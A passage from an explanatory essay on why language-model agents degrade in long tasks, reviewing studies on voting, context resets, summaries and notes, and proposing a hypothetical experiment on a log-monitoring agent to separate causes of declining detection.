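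Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Voting cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9 percent. If one call in 100 were wrong, the chance of a perfect run with voting would be only 34 percent.

The calculation assumes that errors in different calls are independent. To reduce shared errors, the harness discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens. Roughly 10 percent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

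The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Few tasks suit this method as well as the disk puzzle does. The position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to know about earlier moves, and each move has one right answer, which makes votes easy to count. An agent that repairs software may need to know why it rejected an earlier approach, and two good repairs may have no code in common. The researchers also didn't compare the million-move run with one that used voting but kept a growing history, so the run does not show how much the fresh contexts contributed.

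### When recent steps help

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a similar method, with a new context for every move, on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They compared it with occasional restarts, in which the model made as many moves as it could and then continued from the current position in a new context. Using a new context for every move generally worked better, which suggests that even the history within one reply can reduce performance. But GPT-5.2 did better with occasional restarts on the harder puzzles.

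Checkers Jumping also had a few moves that models consistently got wrong. With 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini made errors on some moves more than half the time, typically by omitting one piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. Voting cannot correct a mistake that appears in most of the answers. With voting, o4-mini completed this puzzle in 16 percent of runs.

Pushkin and Abbé raised this to 56 percent by having the model predict eight moves at a time when the votes disagreed. The harness combined predictions that started from the current position with others that started one move earlier, and used only those that matched the moves already made. On a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50 percent of the time when it started from the position where that move was due, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves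 earlier.

A reset can therefore hurt performance even when the new context contains everything the next step requires. Having a few correct steps in the context apparently helped the model get the next one right, just as a history of mistakes can make it perform worse.

### What summaries lose

Most agents cannot continue from a short list of disk positions, so they depend on summaries or notes. Zhu and colleagues tested how well these preserve facts in simulated conversations of 50 sessions, totaling about 122,000 tokens. The user mentioned each fact in the first eight sessions. The table shows how often three models could still report the facts after the last session.

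| What the model could read | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Notes that the model kept itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| The latest session and a summary of the rest | 7% | 2% | 8% |

GPT-4o mini could hardly use the full conversation by then, so replacing it with a summary did little harm. The two newer models could use nearly all of it, so the summary deprived them of information they could have used. A remedy for long contexts can therefore become harmful as models improve. But these summaries were unusually short, limited to 2 percent of the original word count, and longer ones would presumably preserve more.

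Zhu and colleagues followed one fact, the user's favourite cosmetics brand, through a system in which GPT-6 Luna rewrote its whole summary after every session. In session 8, the brand appeared 40 percent of the way through the summary. By session 30, it was 93 percent of the way through. The next few summaries exceeded the limit, so the harness cut off the end and the brand disappeared. At later checks the agent usually said it had no record of the brand, but once it named a different brand.

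GPT-4o mini's notes became inaccurate about the same fact before losing it. They described the user's favourite brand as a shop, and the agent began giving a neighbour's favourite brand as the user's. That answer was plausible, so the user might not have noticed the error. Later, a single update deleted 86 notes.

Keeping the full history does not solve every problem either. In conversations of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna could usually report the latest version of a fact that had changed repeatedly. With 30 versions, it reported the latest one correctly 83 percent of the time, but the number of versions only 6 percent of the time. Keeping a running count would avoid this, just as GPT-4.1 mini could use the position of the disks instead of working through a million earlier moves. But a short record of the current state is not always enough. Mittal's compressed condition also carried a state forward,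 and its models still declined faster.

### Notes, breakdowns and restarts

Adding notes to the full history can also fail to help. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. In half of the planned runs, agents could write notes that the harness repeated in the context at every turn. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, the notes did not improve any model's average score for partial completion.

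Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse with notes and four as unaffected, but both groups include a drop of 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1. Only four models lost more than that, and Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes also used some of the limited number of steps, and the notes were added to the history instead of replacing it. The result is a reason to be careful with notes, but not evidence against resets.

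The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent suddenly stops working coherently. On the longest tasks, they reported meltdowns in 19 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs, typically beginning at about step 17, and in 13 percent of MiniMax M2.5's, typically beginning at about step 24. These two models also had the highest scores on those tasks.

The way they detected meltdowns may explain this. Their program measured how varied the agent's last five tool calls were, and its threshold works out to at least four different tools, with more variety than before. It could therefore flag an agent that was working normally, such as one that searched the web, opened a page, wrote a file and ran a command, and it would miss an agent that repeated one call endlessly. This makes the reported rates poor evidence of how often agents break down.

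Khanal and colleagues recommend saving the agent's progress and starting a new context when a meltdown begins, but they did not test this. They also argue that splitting long tasks into short ones, with a restart between them, could raise Qwen3 30B's success rate from 34 percent to 76 percent, its rate on short tasks. That estimate ignores that every part must succeed. If a long task has four parts and each succeeds 76 percent of the time, all four will succeed only 33 percent of the time.

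Checking the parts would help more. If a test caught every failed part and the agent had one independent second attempt at each, the success rate for the whole task would rise to 79 percent. Restarts would make the second attempt easier to arrange, but most of the benefit in this example comes from detecting the failure.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A successful reset is weak evidence about why an agent got worse, because it removes several possible causes at once. A better experiment would remove them separately. The following design is hypothetical.

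An agent reads entries from a server log, one at a time, and reports any that indicate a break-in. About one entry in 50 does. The engineer tests the agent with a new entry after it has read 20 others, and tests it with the same entry after 1,000, using separate copies so that no copy sees the test entry twice. The late test has five versions:

- **Natural history:** the context contains the agent's own record of the watch.
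- **Error-free history:** the record is the same except that the engineer has corrected every wrong answer.
- **Irrelevant history:** unrelated text of the same length replaces the record.
- **Reset:** the context contains only the instructions.
- **Pause:** the agent waits six hours with its natural history, and nothing enters the context.

Suppose the agent, with its natural history, detects 90 percent of signals early in the run and 80 percent late. For each possible cause, the table shows whether detection would be expected to stay low or recover in the other versions.

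| Possible cause | Error-free history | Irrelevant history | Reset | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Low | Low | Low | Recovers |
| Expectancy | Low | Recovers | Recovers | Low |
| Length | Low | Low | Recovers | Low |
| Self-conditioning | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Low |

Depletion here means that watching uses up something outside the context, which time can restore but new text cannot. To test for it, the engineer would have to make each change on the same running system that had read the log. Depletion is very unlikely in an ordinary agent because its weights are fixed, but the pause is still a useful check on the harness. If detection recovered after the pause, something besides the passing of time would have changed.

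The expectancy and length explanations predict the same results except after an irrelevant history, which is just as long but contains no information about how rare break-ins are. The error-free history tests for self-conditioning, as Sinha and colleagues did by rewriting running sums. It could also make the agent expect break-ins slightly more often, because correcting a missed signal adds a break-in to the record. If several causes contribute, detection may partly recover in more than one version.

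The engineer would need about 200 independent signals in each condition, preferably from 200 separate runs, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 90 to 80 percent. At the rate signals appeared on Mackworth's clock, one person would need more than eight hours to see 200. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that traditional vigilance tasks are less reliable than faster tests because they produce so few responses.

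The engineer would also need ordinary entries to measure false alarms, because the hit rate alone doesn't show whether d′ or *c* changed. Detecting a fall in false alarms from 2 to 0.8 percent would take about 1,500 ordinary entries per condition. If the results suggested expectancy was the cause, the engineer could then put more break-ins into the history while keeping its length the same. This should raise both hits and false alarms.
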